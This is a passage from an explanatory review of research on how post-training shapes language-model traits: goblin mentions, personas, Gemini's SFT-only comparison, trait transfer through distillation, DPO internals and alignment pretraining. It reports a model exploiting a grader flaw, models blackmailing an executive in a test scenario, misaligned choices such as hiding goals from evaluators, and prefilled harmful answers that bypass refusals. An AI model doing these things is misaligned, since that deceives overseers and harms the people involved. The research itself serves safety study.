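| No system prompt, then one system prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

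Training under one system prompt alone produced almost no goblins under other prompts. When the same step followed the earlier training, it raised the goblin rate under other prompts from 46.4% to 68.0%. This fits OpenAI's loop, in which SFT data could have made goblins part of the default before a new round of Nerdy rewards. But the experiment is only a rough parallel, because every training answer contained a goblin and the models learned by imitation.

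A second experiment used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems, under a prompt that described it as an expert Python programmer. A flaw in the grader gave full marks for a useless test the model wrote itself. After training, the model exploited the flaw in 49.8% of its answers with that prompt, 41.8% with no system prompt, and 53.6% with a prompt that told it not to. Rewarding a behaviour under one prompt can therefore make it persist under a prompt that forbids it, at least when the tasks stay the same.

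To contain such leaks, the researchers added a KL penalty that compares the trained model with the original when neither has a system prompt:

loss = task loss + KL(original model ‖ trained model)

In the goblin experiment that used "You are a helpful assistant" as the training prompt, this penalty reduced mentions of goblins under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. Mixing in the original model's own answers worked about as well. In the programming experiment, a similar penalty cut cheating to 0.2% or less under all four prompts and kept most of the gain in accuracy. The usual KL penalty, which applies under the training prompt, also stopped the cheating but lost much of that gain.

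### Giving a model a personality on purpose

Developers also use character training to try to change a model's personality in every context. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open version of the method in *Open Character Training* (2025). They trained Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B to adopt each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and deliberately malicious ones.

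For each persona, the researchers wrote a constitution of about ten first-person statements, such as "I am comfortable acknowledging my own imperfections humorously". They put the constitution in the system prompt of a larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, and used its answers to a set of prompts as the chosen answers. For the rejected answers, they used the responses of the model in training to the same prompts without the constitution. They then ran DPO with β = 0.1, adding a KL penalty and a small SFT term on the chosen answers.

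The researchers left the constitution out of the training examples, so the model learned to be sarcastic even in reply to ordinary requests, as they intended. OpenAI rewarded nerdiness only when the prompt asked for it, but the nerdiness accidentally spread to ordinary answers too.

In the next stage, Maiya and colleagues deliberately trained each model on its own writing, which had happened by accident in OpenAI's loop. Each model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself, all of which were used for SFT. In one biography, a Llama model trained to be nonchalant wrote that its name stood for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

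To test whether the models would keep their personas, the researchers added instructions to 500 prompts, such as telling the model to ignore any role-play and respond naturally. A classifier then guessed the persona from each answer. Models that had only a system prompt often reverted to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering, which adjusts a network's internal activity as it runs, preserved the personas well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. Trained personas were the most recognisable on average.

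In another test, the original model wrote the first answer and the trained model replied to "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when every guess is right, shows how much the SFT stage added.

| Training | Llama | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| DPO, then SFT on the model's own text | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |

So a model's own writing can strengthen a trait that preference training introduced, which makes OpenAI's loop more plausible. But the reflections discussed the persona openly, so they may have had a stronger effect than occasional mentions of goblins in ordinary answers would.

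An AI judge also rated the fully trained models more coherent than prompted ones in 89% of comparisons for Llama, 93% for Qwen and 57% for Gemma. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had written the chosen answers, and the researchers acknowledge that relying on AI judges risks circularity.

The training changed traits that the constitutions did not mention. When given a choice of two traits to adopt, models with the loving persona chose arrogance and similar traits less often than before. Rankings of about 150 traits also became more alike across the three models, with the average correlation rising from 0.44 to 0.87. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) found that such side effects follow patterns but are hard to predict. The best predictor of one model's changes was how the same method and data had changed other models.

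Maiya and colleagues report little or no loss of general ability except with the malicious persona, whose constitution calls for misleading answers. Most of their benchmark results support this, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell from 54.7 to about 47 or 48 with both benevolent personas they tested.

Their DPO stage could also amplify mentions of goblins along with the humour if the teacher's humorous answers mentioned them more often than the student's did. DPO multiplied section headings in a similar way in the experiment by Geng and colleagues. The student could also pick up other habits of its teacher from the pairs.

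A deliberately trained character can also generalize too little, or later rewards can weaken it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, found that a model still learns to break its character's rules when reinforcement learning rewards it for doing so, although some of the character survives.

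## Gemini with and without reinforcement learning

Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties* (2026) examines how much reinforcement learning contributes to a chatbot's behaviour by leaving it out. The company's interpretability team took the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash and ran only SFT on them, using Gemini's usual mixture of examples. They then compared the results with the production models, which had also gone through the later stages, including reinforcement learning.

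### Close results across the tests

The team compared the models on several kinds of test:

- **Alignment dilemmas.** An AI judge counted how often the model made the wrong decision, and how often it seemed aware that it was in a test.
- **Refusals.** The team measured over-refusal on harmless prompts that look harmful, and unsafe answers to harmful ones.
- **Cheating.** The model had to speed up an algorithm, timed by a script that it could not edit. A judge counted the attempts in which it cheated.
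- **Real use.** Judges looked for unwanted behaviours in the models' responses to 50,000 anonymized prompts from free users of AI Studio, Google's site for trying out its models. Many of the cases they flagged were probably false alarms.

The team plotted the results with 95% confidence intervals and found the SFT-only and production models "remarkably similar" on every test. They had expected a larger difference. They conclude that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pretraining and SFT combined. They warn against extending this conclusion to other model families and say it may change in future versions of Gemini.

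The title attributes the result to SFT, but the comparison has no pretrained-only model, so it can't separate the effect of SFT from that of pretraining. One reader of the post asked about this distinction, and another suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be weak. The results can't rule that out, because they show how little Gemini's later training changed these scores, not how much such training could change them. Two models with the same refusal rate may also refuse different requests.

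Later training stages have mattered more in other models. A longer run of reinforcement learning raised Olmo 3 Think's safety score by almost 15 points, and Goodfire's *probe based data attribution* describes a harmful behaviour that emerged in OLMo 2 during DPO.

### How a habit can survive reinforcement learning

Many rewards are indifferent to a model's manner. If a program fixes a bug, the tests pass whether the model's reasoning was calm or distressed. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* (2026) works out what happens to such a trait when a policy chooses among a few actions. Each action has a score, θ, that sets its probability, and training changes the score in proportion to

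π(action) × (reward for the action − average reward)

Suppose actions 1 and 2 both solve the task and earn the same reward, r. Subtracting one update from the other shows that log[π(1)/π(2)] changes in proportion to

(π(1) − π(2)) × (r − average reward)

The second factor is positive as long as some attempts still fail. So whichever successful action was more common at the start becomes more common relative to the other, even though it earns no more reward.

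For example, suppose after SFT a model solves a problem calmly in 10% of attempts, solves it while sounding distressed in 30%, and fails in the other 60%. These equations predict that by the time it succeeds in 99% of attempts, it will solve the problem while sounding distressed in 95% and calmly in 4%.

Geodesic stresses that its toy models don't prove that large language models behave this way. In Gemini, the measured rates stayed close to where SFT had left them and did not generally rise. But the toy models explain why a trait can outlast a training stage that never rewarded it.

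It also suggests that the starting point should matter less after longer training if cheating earns more reward than honest work. If cheating earns an average reward of 1 and honest work earns 0.8, a policy that rarely cheats at first learns to work honestly, but enough further training moves it to cheating. Geodesic Research therefore thinks that long-horizon reinforcement learning, which trains models on extended tasks, may be the most critical source of misalignment. Gemini's scores may not stay similar as developers increase this kind of training.

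### Swapping answers between Gemini and Olmo

If SFT gives a model an unwanted trait, the obvious remedy is to delete the examples that show it. In a follow-up from June 2026, *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Google DeepMind reports that this often works poorly. The team studied three traits of SFT-only Gemini:

- **Date confusion.** The model doubts that it is really 2026. The test asks it to summarize documents from that year, using 800 prompts.
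- **Negative emotion.** The model expresses distress when a user keeps telling it that it is wrong. A judge rates the intensity from 0 to 10.
- **Blackmail.** In a contrived scenario, the model is an agent with access to a company's emails and can use an executive's affair as leverage.

The cause could lie in the SFT answers, in the prompts or in the pretrained model. To separate these, the team borrowed from Olmo 3, which did not show the traits after its own SFT. (Olmo rarely even recognised the opportunity for blackmail, so it may have lacked the ability rather than the inclination.)

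They took 10,000 random prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data and fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on them several times, changing only the answers. One set of answers was the original from Olmo's data, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 each wrote another set.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, but not when the team used Olmo's originals. Both runs used the same student and prompts, so the answers must have caused the difference. The results with Kimi and GLM supported this, since teachers that showed more of a trait tended to have students that also showed more of it. However, students doubted the date less often than their teachers did and blackmailed more often.

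Negative emotion, by contrast, fell when the team switched from Gemini's prompts to Olmo's, and after that the choice of teacher made little difference. Gemini still expressed more negative emotion than Olmo when both were trained on the same Olmo data, so pretraining seems to contribute as well.

### Why replacing answers worked and deleting prompts did not

The team then looked for the examples responsible for each trait. They selected the 734 prompts where either Gemini's or Olmo's answer mentioned a date for date confusion, and the 540 where either answer involved roleplay for blackmail. The table shows what happened to the trait in each case.

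| Selected prompts | All other prompts | Trait |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's answers | Olmo's answers | Present |
| Olmo's answers | Gemini's answers | Absent |
| Deleted | Gemini's answers | Present |
| Deleted | Olmo's answers | Absent |

The top and third rows show that Gemini's answers to either the selected prompts or the rest could produce the trait. Deleting the selected prompts therefore removed only one source of it. The deletion also left the student with no examples of how to handle a date or a role, so the student relied on what it had learned elsewhere. Olmo's answers provided such examples, and they showed a different behaviour.

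The team thinks that Gemini's blackmail comes from a readiness to play roles, but many other parts of the data could also pass it on. Using Gemini's answers for just 89 prompts, less than 1% of the data, increased blackmail. On these prompts, one of the models had refused a request from a safety dataset. Date confusion was concentrated in fewer parts of the data, and none of the other selections affected it more than their size would predict.

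Arthur Conmy repeated parts of this work with public models in *open distillation of hereditary traits 1* (2026). In the blackmail test, the teacher was Gemma 4 31B, which blackmailed nearly every time, and the student was Nemotron 3 Super. Conmy then either deleted the 844 roleplay prompts from a set of 20,000 or replaced their answers with ones from Qwen3.5-9B, which rarely blackmails.

| Training | Blackmail rate |
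|---|---|
| None | 4.7% |
| All of Gemma's answers | 25.8% |
| Roleplay prompts deleted | 26.2% |
| Roleplay answers replaced | 8.7% |

Nemotron had already been post-trained. When Conmy used a base version of Qwen3.5-9B as the student, almost no blackmail transferred, so transfer also depends on the student model.

Conmy's test of political censorship is more striking. Qwen3.5-9B denied about 44% of documented facts on topics such as Tiananmen. The student, a base version of Llama 3.2 3B, denied about 1% before training on Qwen's answers to general prompts and about 35% afterwards, even with every answer on sensitive Chinese topics removed (only four of 20,000). Adding 660 prompts about China with answers from a more honest model cut the rate to about 5%, while Qwen's own answers to the same prompts raised it to 48%.

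Supplying good examples also worked in Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*. SFT on synthetic chats that demonstrated new traits instilled them robustly in Gemini 3 Flash, including in situations unlike the training data.

### What a filter can miss

Anthropic has described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to it. For instance, a student trained on number sequences from a teacher that likes owls comes to prefer owls. This happens only when both models start from the same base model. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash start from different ones, and Conmy used teachers and students from different families, so subliminal learning is an unlikely explanation here.

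Another possibility is that filters miss mild versions of a trait. Conmy removed every answer in which a judge found even slight negative emotion, but the student still expressed more negative emotion than a student trained on a calmer teacher's answers. Combining several judges raised the number of deletions from 1,011 to 1,988 but lowered the average score only from 0.68 to 0.63 out of 10.

The student may also need very few examples to learn a behaviour. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* (2026), trained a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on about 25,000 SFT examples. They ranked the examples by their likely contribution to each of seven behaviours, deleted the top 10% or 25%, and retrained the model. For most behaviours, this reduced the behaviour no more than deleting examples at random. Only about 0.2% of the examples contained phrases like "your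 feelings are valid", but the model kept using such phrases even after the researchers deleted the top 10%.

Poor detection probably isn't the whole explanation. When Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, their AI judge found 97% of the bad examples. Deleting those examples reduced the resulting misbehaviour from 19% of answers to zero.

They suspect that most of the seven behaviours were already present before SFT, as part of the assistant characters a model has learned. The Olmo model had been through mid-training, which included instruction data, and further training on coding problems alone brought out habits such as presenting both sides of an argument. Refusal was the exception, since coding problems did not increase it and deleting the relevant examples reduced it. The training was so light that only about half of the model's test answers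 were usable, compared with 98% for the published Olmo 3, so full-scale SFT might give different results.

Filtering therefore seems to work best when a behaviour depends on a recognisable set of examples. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) found a similar limit after deliberately adding traits to SFT and DPO data. For broad, diffuse traits, removing the relevant tokens was less reliable than other remedies, such as changing the reward.

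### Preference training at one remove

These results complicate the original comparison. SFT-only Gemini had no reinforcement learning of its own, but the models that write SFT answers have often been trained with it. Lambert's *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* describes SFT and mid-training as the stages where developers rely most on other models' output. The effects of an earlier generation's preference training can therefore reach a new model that learns to imitate its answers, much as mentions of goblins may have passed from one GPT-5 model to the next.

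Google DeepMind's accounts don't give the share of Gemini's SFT data that came from such models. But the follow-up attributes date confusion and blackmail largely to the SFT teacher, and notes that a behaviour is easier to pass on once a teacher has it, for example through reinforcement learning. Swapping in Kimi, GLM or Olmo's original answers can't isolate this route, because those teachers had also been through reinforcement learning.

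To separate the two routes, a developer could train two teachers from the same base model on the same SFT data and give only one of them preference training. Both would answer the same prompts. The developer would then train identical new models on each set of answers, and give half of those models preference training of their own. With invented over-refusal rates, the results might be:

| Teacher | New model, SFT only | New model, SFT and preference training |
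|---|---|---|
| Without preference training | 4% | 12% |
| With preference training | 11% | 12% |

The Gemini experiment resembles the bottom row, where the new model's own preference training adds only one point because the teacher has already passed on most of the effect. Without that inheritance, the same stage adds eight points, as in the top row. If the top left figure were also 11%, the caution would instead come from pretraining or from the SFT data that both teachers shared.

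*Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) uses matched teachers in this way to study traits that researchers add on purpose. To study preference training the same way, researchers would need teachers whose own SFT answers came from people or from models without preference training. Otherwise, preference training could already have influenced the teachers through those answers.

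The developer would also need to compare answers of similar length and quality. In *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026), students trained on different teachers' answers to identical prompts adopted their teachers' reasoning length, and the strongest teacher produced the weakest student. If preference training made a teacher's reasoning longer, a student might refuse more or less often just because it had learned to reason longer.

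## What preference training changes inside the network

The Gemini comparison looked only at what the models wrote. Researchers can also compare a model's weights and internal activity before and after training. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for GPT-2 medium, a 2019 base model with about 355 million parameters, which they trained with DPO to write less toxic text.

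### The neurons that promote swear words

A language model represents the text so far as a vector, a list of numbers that each layer updates in turn. In GPT-2 medium, the vector has 1,024 numbers and passes through 24 layers. Its final version determines the probability of each possible next token.

Each layer contains a block of 4,096 neurons. A neuron has a key vector, k, which determines when it activates, and a value vector, v, which it adds to the running vector, x:

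update from the block = Σ mᵢ·vᵢ, where mᵢ = g(x·kᵢ)

The function g leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps negative numbers to values near zero. A neuron therefore adds a lot of its value vector when x lines up with its key, and very little otherwise.

To find the neurons that promote toxic text, Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on the model's final vectors for about 560,000 online comments. The probe classified 94% of held-out comments correctly, so a single direction separates most toxic comments from non-toxic ones. The researchers then looked for value vectors close to that direction. One of them promotes common swear words, and another promotes "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant". Subtracting the swear-word vector from the model's final vector lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke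 toxic text.

### What DPO did to them

To make the preference pairs, the researchers had GPT-2 continue sentences from Wikipedia. Its ordinary continuation was the chosen answer. For the rejected answer, they used the probe to steer the model towards toxic text. DPO on these pairs lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 and made the model only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. GPT-2 had continued the word "Holy" with a swear word before training, but afterwards it continued with "cow, this is a great book!"

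Lee and colleagues found that the weights had barely changed. The cosine similarity between the weights before and after training, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was above 0.99 throughout the network. The value vectors that promote swear words were still there, but their neurons activated less. Many neurons in earlier layers had each shifted slightly, and together these shifts moved x, the vector reaching the toxic neurons, away from those neurons' keys.

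Most of these earlier value vectors had shifted in the opposite direction to the change in x. These shifts still contribute to the change in x because most neurons are inactive on any given input, and an inactive neuron in GPT-2 has a slightly negative activation, which reverses the direction of the value vector it adds. Lee and colleagues suspect the changes were so small and widespread because DPO's loss keeps the policy near the reference model.

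If the toxic neurons are intact, making them more sensitive should bring the old behaviour back. The researchers multiplied the key vectors of seven of them by ten, and toxicity rose to 0.458, about its level before DPO. DPO had taught the model to bypass its ability to write toxic text but had not removed that ability. Attempting a similar reversal requires access to the model's weights, which people using a chatbot through a website don't have.

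### A change spread across the network

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, repeated the training on GPT-2 and three newer models. In each original model, they then set selected neurons to their average activations after DPO to measure how much of DPO's effect this reproduced. The table gives the toxicity scores.

| Model | Before DPO | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons changed | Four groups changed |
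|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |

The 256 neurons most closely aligned with toxicity account for only 2.5% to 24% of DPO's effect. The four groups in the last column contain every neuron that pushed less towards toxicity after DPO, slightly more than half of the neurons in each model. Some of these neurons make toxic words more likely and became less active, while others make them less likely and became more active. The groups also separate neurons with positive activations from those with negative ones. The remaining neurons pushed slightly more towards toxicity after DPO, which probably explains why changing only the four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in two of the models.

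This revises the account of how DPO works, but it does not contradict the reversal in GPT-2, because amplifying seven neurons tenfold can produce toxic text even if dampening them did little to suppress it. Yang and colleagues also found that adjusting the activations of 55% of neurons by 1% reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though the text matched reference passages slightly less well.

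### How many weights change

The changes also appear to be very small in larger models. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared published models before and after a stage of training and counted the weights that changed by no more than 0.00001.

| Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|
| DPO, Tülu 3 8B | 81.4% |
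| DPO, Tülu 3 70B | 95.2% |
| GRPO, DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 86.0% |
| DPO on unfamiliar answers, Zephyr 7B | 7.7% |
| SFT on the model's own selected answers, Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 91.2% |
| Ordinary SFT, several models | 6% to 15% |

The changed weights were spread through nearly all the layers. When the researchers repeated a DPO run and froze every weight that had not changed the first time, they got almost the same model. The last three rows suggest that how many weights change depends less on the method than on the data. Training on answers the model was already likely to write leaves most weights unchanged, whether the method is DPO or SFT.

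Much of this stability comes from rounding. Developers usually store these models in bfloat16, a number format that drops changes smaller than roughly 1/256 of a weight's size. Miahi and Belilovsky found in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) that each step of reinforcement learning produced adjustments for about 99% of the weights, but about 99% of the rounded values stayed the same. At their learning rate, a typical step moves a weight by about 0.000003. A weight of 0.02 has to move by about 0.00008 before its rounded value changes, which would take around 26 steps in the same direction. Training software usually keeps a more precise copy of the weights, in which these small steps can add up.

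In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) repeated their reinforcement learning in a number format more precise than bfloat16. The model performed identically, but no weights stayed unchanged. These experiments used tasks with checkable answers, but the Tülu 3 models are also in bfloat16, so rounding presumably inflates their share of unchanged weights too.

Rounding alone doesn't explain the pattern of unchanged weights. In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied a test designed for bfloat16 to models with up to 30 billion parameters. They found that 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6% to 18.8% after SFT. Five runs that used different data and algorithms on the same starting model changed many of the same weights, more than chance would predict, so the starting model seems to influence which weights visibly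 change. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the share of unchanged weights falls as reinforcement learning continues.

None of these percentages measures how much behaviour changed. Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measure that predicts how much of its earlier skills a model forgets. In a small image classifier, the KL divergence between the outputs before and after training explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, while three measures of weight change explained 34% to 58%. In language models, KL divergence explained 71%.

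### Which tokens change

Another approach compares the base and chat models' choices one token at a time. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023), in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, had Llama 2 7B Chat answer 1,000 prompts. At each token, they gave the base model the prompt and the answer so far, and checked how highly it ranked the chat model's next token. The base model ranked that token first 77.7% of the time and among its top three 92.2% of the time.

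The tokens outside the base model's top three were mostly words that set the manner of an answer, such as "Thank", "However" and "Remember", or words that begin a refusal, such as "cannot" and "sorry". In an answer about a dog breed, the base model would also have chosen "Chihuahua" and the facts about its size. The two models also agreed more as an answer went on.

This comparison covers SFT and RLHF together. Two other pairs of models, in which the tuned version had been through only SFT, had similarly few shifted tokens, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of preference training. The method also understates how much the models' complete answers would differ, because the base model always continues text that the chat model wrote. At a rate of 7.8%, a 100-token answer contains about eight tokens that the base model was unlikely to choose, and a different choice at any one of them could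 have changed the rest of the answer.

Lin and colleagues then prompted the base models, without further training, using general instructions and three example answers in a chatbot's style. On the researchers' own test, the prompted base models matched or beat their tuned versions, Mistral 7B Instruct and Llama 2 70B Chat.

### Safety training and the start of an answer

The changes related to refusals are also concentrated at the start of a response. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) compared the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B on harmful answers to 330 requests. Each chat model's predictions differed from its base model's far more over the first few tokens than later on.

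Opening an answer with a refusal makes the rest of it much less likely to be harmful, even without preference training. Starting the base Llama model's answers with a refusal phrase cut the share of harmful answers from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. Pretraining had already taught the model that text which begins by declining a request rarely goes on to fulfil it.

The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening. Suppose both are 90% in a base model, which makes 81% overall. If training cuts the probability of the opening to 0.1% but doesn't change the probability of the rest, the total falls to 0.09%. The model looks safe in ordinary tests, but once a harmful opening is in place, it still completes the answer 90% of the time. Qi and colleagues argue that this helps explain several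 known weaknesses of safety training.

Ordinary training data does little to teach a model to refuse once it has started to comply. People who write example answers don't start to help with a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, if the policy nearly always opens with a refusal, the reward model rarely scores a response that begins by complying.

To remedy this, the researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 256 harmful requests, often placing a refusal after the beginning of a harmful answer, and mixed in ordinary requests to preserve its usefulness. In tests that started the model partway into harmful answers, it completed 42% to 57% of them before this training and 3% to 5% afterwards. Its win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%. A second remedy limits how far later fine-tuning can change the first five tokens of an answer, and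 also kept harmful answers rare.

Later studies suggest this shallowness is avoidable. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested a version of DPO that trains in stages. Averaged over three models, it suppressed unsafe text between the 20th and 100th tokens about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harm becomes easier to detect in a model's internal activity as a harmful answer gets longer, though it is easiest to detect when researchers insert the tokens that normally open the assistant's turn. Models may therefore still represent harm at points in an answer where training never taught them to stop.

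### Is post-training superficial?

These results seem to favour *LIMA*'s Superficial Alignment Hypothesis. The argument for it has four steps:

1. A base model already has almost all the knowledge and ability that the finished assistant uses.
2. Post-training needs few examples and changes few weights or tokens.
3. Such a small change can teach only a format or a style.
4. Post-training is therefore superficial.

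The first step is well supported for facts, as the Chihuahua example illustrates. For abilities, it depends on what it means for a model to "have" one. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose a definition based on the length of a computer program:

C(task at score δ | model) = length of the shortest program that reaches score δ using the model

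The program that adapts a model to a task can contain a prompt, training examples or new weights, so all three can be compared by length. Nobody can compute the shortest length exactly, so the researchers looked for short programs that work. With models of 3 to 32 billion parameters, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong results on some tasks in mathematics, translation and following instructions. But the best performance from a model that had only been pretrained often required megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training shortened the required program by several orders of magnitude. A base model may therefore have an ability that is very hard to use, and making it easy to use is a substantial change.

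How much a model appears to change during training depends on the measure. Most of its weights can be unchanged in one number format and almost none in another. The measure also matters for activations, as Chopra (2026) found in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*. After supervised fine-tuning on refusals, activations in a late layer of Gemma 3 1B had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with those from before training. When Chopra broke the same activations down into more interpretable features, the similarity was 0.71.

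The third step is the weakest, because a small change inside a model can have a large effect on what it does. Suppose a user asks whether a city should ban cars from its centre, and training changes the first word of a 200-word answer from "Yes" to "No". The other 199 words may be exactly what the base model would write after "No", so a token comparison would count one change, although the stance has reversed. Words that seem stylistic, such as "cannot" and "sorry", often decide whether the user gets any help. Measuring the change by program length has the same limitation, since an instruction to refuse every request fits in a few bytes.

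The hypothesis is therefore a reasonable account of where an assistant's facts come from, but a poor predictor of how much training can change the assistant's defaults, refusals or stances.

"Superficial" can also mean easy to undo, which is a separate claim. The reversal in GPT-2 supports that claim for one behaviour in a small model. Qi and colleagues' first remedy is evidence against it, because training on 256 well-chosen examples made refusals much harder to bypass. Both cases involved little training, so the amount of training alone doesn't determine how easily a behaviour can be undone.

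## Models given different pretraining text

Researchers can directly test how much an assistant's values depend on pretraining by changing the pretraining text and keeping everything else the same. They rarely do this, because each version of the text requires training a new model from scratch. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) varied the text about AI systems. The web has many novels, films and essays about AI that deceives people or seizes power. A model that learns from them how an AI usually acts may act the same way when a developer tells it that it is an AI assistant. The researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against the intentions of developers or users.

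### Matched models

The models had 6.9 billion parameters and cost about $35,000 each. Every one trained on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of mid-training text. The main versions were:

- **Ordinary text**, with no changes.
- **AI text removed.** A blocklist took out about 9% of the documents, and the researchers repeated others to fill the gap.
- **Good-AI documents added.** About 1% of the text described an AI that faces a high-stakes choice and acts well.
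- **Bad-AI documents added.** The same share described an AI that acts badly.

Other language models wrote the added documents, in forms such as news articles, lecture transcripts and film plots. In two further versions, the researchers added documents only during the last billion tokens of training, about half of which were synthetic. These two models were trained on roughly a tenth as many of the documents.

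Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 4,174 questions to test the models, based on writing about AI safety. Each question describes a situation and offers two actions. In one question, the model is designing its successor and can either make it loyal to the developers' stated goals, or make it loyal to the model's own goals and hide this from evaluators. The researchers asked every question in eight formats, four of them with the options reversed. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The other 1,503 questions, drawn from textbooks, had no matching documents.

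All the models then went through the same post-training, which used Olmo 3 Instruct's SFT examples and preference pairs but no reinforcement learning. The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model chose the misaligned action. Guessing would give 50%.

| Pretraining text | Base, matched questions | Base, textbook questions | Post-trained, matched | Post-trained, textbook |
|---|---|---|---|---|
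| Ordinary | 44.7 | 39.6 | 34.9 | 29.2 |
| AI text removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 30.8 | 24.6 |
| Good-AI documents throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 13.2 | 9.6 |
| Bad-AI documents throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 26.9 | 19.0 |
| Good-AI documents at the end | 0.9 | 0.6 | 15.2 | 12.6 |
| Bad-AI documents at the end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 45.7 | 39.0 |

Adding good-AI documents had a much larger effect than removing AI text, and the effect carried over to the textbook questions. A model that has never read about an AI in a dilemma has little relevant text to draw on, whereas the good-AI documents often describe the tempting option and explain why the AI rejects it. Adding documents at the end of training changed the base models more than spreading ten times as many throughout training.

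### How much survived post-training

After post-training, the gap between the ordinary model and the good-AI model on the matched questions shrank from 35.5 points to 21.7, or about 61% of its original size. The post-trained models had no system prompt in this comparison, although the base models had been told that they were an AI. When the post-trained models were given the system prompt "You are an AI assistant", the gap was 28.6 points, or 81% of the original.

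Other differences shrank or reversed after post-training. The model trained without AI text was 14 points better than the ordinary model before post-training, but only 4 points better afterwards. The model trained with bad-AI documents throughout went from 6 points worse than the ordinary model to 8 points better. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour can make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. However, they proposed this after seeing the result, and the model given bad-AI documents at the end of training was 11 points worse than the ordinary one after post-training.

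Post-training brought the models' rates of misaligned actions closer together, as training on shared examples might. Under the formula for the best RLHF policy, if the reward gap between two actions is the same for every model, training should multiply each model's odds of the misaligned action by the same factor. The ordinary model's odds fell by about a third. The same factor would have taken the good-AI model from 9.2% to about 6%, but its rate rose to 13.2%.

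It was also a weak test of what post-training can do. Olmo 3's safety data mostly concerns dangerous or toxic requests from users, and contains little about AIs that might deceive their developers. The published Olmo 3 7B, which had different pretraining text, more post-training and none of the added documents, chose the misaligned action only 15.2% of the time. Pretraining text can clearly change these scores, but a developer can get a low score without adding special documents.

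The effects were fairly narrow. Post-training removed most of the differences between the models on tests of personality traits such as narcissism and psychopathy. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports advice, all four main versions began giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects. Training on the good-AI documents also lowered average benchmark scores from 0.49 to 0.45, with losses of 11 points on two reasoning tests.

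Each version was trained only once, so the smaller differences could be due to chance. Choosing between A and B in a described situation is also very different from acting in one, and models of this size can't act well enough to test that.

### Reward models that prefer love or freedom

Pretraining can also affect values through the reward model. Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, so it starts with whatever that model has learned. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) examined ten leading reward models built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to prompts such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

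One developer trained two of these reward models on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Llama to variations of "Freedom". To test whether this was part of a wider pattern, the researchers used a list from psychology of words about agency (such as success and ability) and communion (such as family and friendship). On 27 positively worded prompts, such as the one about the greatest thing, the Llama reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma models did, and the Gemma models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on 27 negatively worded prompts, such as one about the worst thing ever, so the models weren't just giving certain words high scores regardless of the prompt.

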